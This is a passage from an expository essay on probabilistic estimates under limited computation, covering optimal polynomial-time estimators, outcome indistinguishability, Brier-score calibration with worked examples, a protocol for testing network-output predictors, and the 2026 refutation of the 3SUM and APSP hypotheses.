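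*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea from beliefs to decisions. Each hypothesis specifies actions and predicts their rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose actions earn the high rewards predicted. The theory covers decisions made before calculations are finished, but it again sets no deadline for the tests.

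### The best estimate that a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet about a car's number plate. A friend offers you 10 to 1 that 7614829 is composite. You can't work out in your head whether it's prime, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, and ruling out those three divisors raises the probability to a little over 20%. At those odds you should take the bet, even though you will lose it, since the number is composite ($7614829 = 271 \times 28099$).

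Kosoy judges an estimator by its average over many questions instead of its answer to one. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and draw the questions from a distribution $\mathcal{D}^k$, where larger $k$ usually means harder questions. A polynomial-time program $P$ is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x) - f(x))^2\big] \leq \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

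where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$. The squared error is the Brier score, and lower is better.

It may seem odd that a fixed yes-or-no function has a best probabilistic predictor, since predicting $f$ itself would score zero. But the best predictor has to be a program within the limit. Suppose such a program can't tell the questions in some group apart, and a share $r$ of their answers are yes. If it gives them all the probability $p$, its average score on them is

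$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2.$$

The best choice is $p = r$. The remaining $r(1-r)$ comes from being unable to tell the yes answers from the no answers.

For the small network, we can imitate limits on computation by limiting what the predictor uses. The output is yes if $y$ exceeds 1/3.

| What the predictor uses | Best probabilities of yes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 20% | 0.158 |
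| Only the sign of $x_1$ | 39% if positive, 0% if negative | 0.119 |
| The exact value of $x_1$ | 59% at $x_1 = 1.3$, for example | 0.088 |
| Both inputs | 0% or 100% | 0 |

In some cases from cryptography, even polynomial time isn't enough. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Any such function can be used to build a question about a single bit of the hidden input that no polynomial-time program can answer noticeably better than by guessing. Even when the bit is fully determined, the best estimate such a program can give is always 1/2. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which has not been proved.

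Kosoy shows that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some conditions they are calibrated, they add up correctly for mutually exclusive answers, and they multiply when knowing one answer doesn't help a fast program predict the other. A closely related definition requires that no fast program can compute a number that correlates with the estimator's error. The Alignment Research Center's accuracy test imposed the same condition for a few chosen predictors.

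An estimator that is optimal in a slightly weaker sense exists whenever a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The construction tries every program up to a certain length on those examples and keeps the one with the lowest squared error, which is far too slow to use. It is also hard to prove that a particular fast estimator is optimal, because that requires proving that no other fast program does better.

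### Predictions that pass for real outputs

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define good predictions by whether a test program can tell their consequences from reality. They had predictions about people in mind, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, but the definition also covers a network's outputs. The test program $A$ receives a random input $x$ and an answer. The answer is either the true one, $f(x)$, or the result $\tilde{o}$ of tossing a coin that lands on yes with the predicted probability $p(x)$. The predictor passes if, for every test program in a chosen class,

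$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(x, f(x)) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(x, \tilde{o}) = 1\big]\Big| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Suppose someone always predicts 20% for the small network. A test program that looks only at the answers can't distinguish the true answers from the coin tosses, because 20% are yes in both cases. Another program can output 1 when the answer is yes and $x_1$ is negative. It never outputs 1 with the true answers but does so for about 10% of inputs with the coin tosses, so the predictor fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. A program that runs the network would reject every prediction except the truth. If no program in the class could distinguish the yes inputs from the no inputs, a fixed prediction would pass, even though the network is deterministic.

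The definition has four levels, depending on what the test program may see. At the first, it sees only inputs and answers. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each input. At the third, it can also ask for predictions on inputs of its choice, and at the fourth, it can also read the predictor's code. Passing at the second level is essentially equivalent to being calibrated both overall and within every group the test programs can pick out.

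For the two lower levels, the predictor needs a circuit only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as the test programs. In the known construction for the third level, the predictor's size has $1/\varepsilon^2$ in an exponent. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions, the two upper levels need predictors of more than polynomial size. Running the network can then take less compute than building the predictor. The standard is most useful when the test programs are much smaller than the network.

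### Scoring ten predictions

Suppose a forecaster has time to look only at $x_1$. They give 10% to yes if it is below 0.5, and 60% otherwise. Here are their predictions for ten inputs:

| Input | Prediction | $y$ | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 0.4) | 10% | 0 | No | 0.01 |
| (0.9, −0.5) | 60% | 0.76 | Yes | 0.16 |
| (0.2, 1.1) | 10% | −0.80 | No | 0.01 |
| (1.6, 0.7) | 60% | 0.08 | No | 0.36 |
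| (−0.3, −0.8) | 10% | 0 | No | 0.01 |
| (0.7, −1.4) | 60% | 0.70 | Yes | 0.16 |
| (−0.7, 1.5) | 10% | −0.78 | No | 0.01 |
| (1.1, −0.2) | 60% | 0.60 | Yes | 0.16 |
| (0.4, −0.6) | 10% | 0.40 | Yes | 0.81 |
| (2.0, 1.3) | 60% | −0.24 | No | 0.36 |

The squared errors add up to 2.05, so the Brier score is 0.205. To check calibration, we group the predictions by probability and compare each probability with the share of yes answers in its group. Three of the five questions given 60% had the answer yes, which matches the prediction exactly. One of the five given 10% did, which is 20%. Miscalibration therefore contributes $\tfrac12 (0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.005$ to the score. The other 0.200 arises because each group contains both yes and no answers.

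Someone who gave 40% to all ten inputs would have been perfectly calibrated, since four answers were yes, but would have had a Brier score of 0.240. Forecasters can also easily fake calibration by giving 80% to a few things they are sure of, which raises the success rate of their 80% predictions. The Brier score penalises this, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating their actual credence.

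Ten questions are too few to judge a forecaster. Over many Gaussian inputs, this forecaster's rule would score about 0.104, half of what it scored here. Three yes answers out of five would occur 35% of the time if the true rate were 60%, and 13% of the time if it were 30%. Measuring the success rate for a given predicted probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 answers to questions assigned that probability.

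The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare outputs. If an output has a probability of one in a million, predicting one in a thousand worsens the score by only 0.000001. A score that depends on the ratio of the predicted and true probabilities, like the loss Wu and Hilton used, is better for such outputs.

### A test protocol

Suppose we have a method that reads a network's weights and gives probabilities for claims about its average outputs. A fair test could go like this:

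1. **Fix the questions.** Collect 300 trained networks, each with 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs. For each output, ask whether its average over Gaussian inputs exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.
2. **Hold out whole networks.** Use 200 networks to develop the method and keep the other 100, with their 1,000 questions, for the test. Put networks trained from the same starting weights on the same side.
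3. **Fix the budget.** Allow the arithmetic of 1,000 forward passes per network, or about 265 million multiplications. Covariance propagation, which costs about as much as 512 passes at this width, fits within it.
4. **Record every prediction before computing the answers.** Don't allow anyone to skip a question.
5. **Find the answers.** Run each held-out network on 10 million fresh inputs. The typical error is then 100 times smaller than with 1,000 runs. Decide beforehand to drop any question whose average is still within three standard errors of its threshold.
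6. **Compare Brier scores** with those of sampling at the same cost, and with a forecaster who always gives the share of yes answers among the 200 development networks.

The sampling forecaster turns its runs into a probability by comparing their average with the threshold, measured in standard errors. Suppose 1,000 runs give an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.50. The standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{1000} = 0.019$, so the average is 1.05 standard errors above the threshold, and the forecaster assigns yes a probability of about 85%.

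We hold out whole networks because questions about one network tend to share an answer, like the questions that depend on one digit of π. If some of a network's outputs were in the development set, a method could use the fact that this network's averages tend to be high to do well on the others. For the same reason, we should compare scores network by network. Suppose the method scores 0.12 and sampling 0.14, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.08 across the 100 networks. The standard error of the average gap is 0.008, so the advantage of 0.02 is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent could make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

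The budget covers only the computation used to make predictions. If a method took a lot of computation to develop, or needs a separate explanation of each network, we should report that too. ARC's estimation contest also counted arithmetic against each entry, but it scored estimates of averages, not probabilities.

### A shared belief that failed

This protocol works only for questions that somebody can answer. For open mathematical claims, people often rely on expert opinion and a long record of failed attempts. In October 2026, two claims with very strong support of this kind turned out to be false.

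The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in an $n$-point network, and the textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps. Researchers worked on both problems for decades but made only small improvements that left the exponents at 2 and 3. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses state that no algorithm can lower these exponents. In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues call the 3SUM hypothesis central to the study of exact running times.

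*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm behind the result and verified the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared within the month.

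Much of the evidence for the hypotheses was less independent than it looked. Researchers had shown that a faster algorithm for any one of many problems would give faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP or both. Decades of failure on all those problems therefore looked like a lot of separate evidence, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "the evidence seemed good". But the same links meant that one new idea could refute the hypotheses together. That idea was a fast method for a problem about triangles in sparse graphs, a problem many had come to regard as one of the most reliably hard in the field.

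*Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, by Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, had based its results on seemingly safer versions of the hypotheses, for arbitrary real numbers, but those were also refuted. The algorithm modifies a method for multiplying matrices that had been known since 1982. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

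The failure doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. If they had given 95% to each of 20 unrelated hypotheses, they should have expected one to be false. 3SUM and APSP should count as closer to one failure than two, because the same algorithm refuted both. Even a single refutation still worsens the score considerably, since a 95% credence in a false claim has a Brier score of 0.90.

A slightly different claim, that 3SUM would stay about as slow in practice, has held so far. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Halving the number of steps would take a list of $2^{1250}$ numbers.

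Claims that a prediction is the best possible can fail in the same way. When we say that no fast program can improve on 1/2 for some network's outputs, we usually assume without proof that a problem is hard. The October result doesn't affect one-way functions, but a credence that depends on them should allow for the chance that someone finds a faster algorithm.
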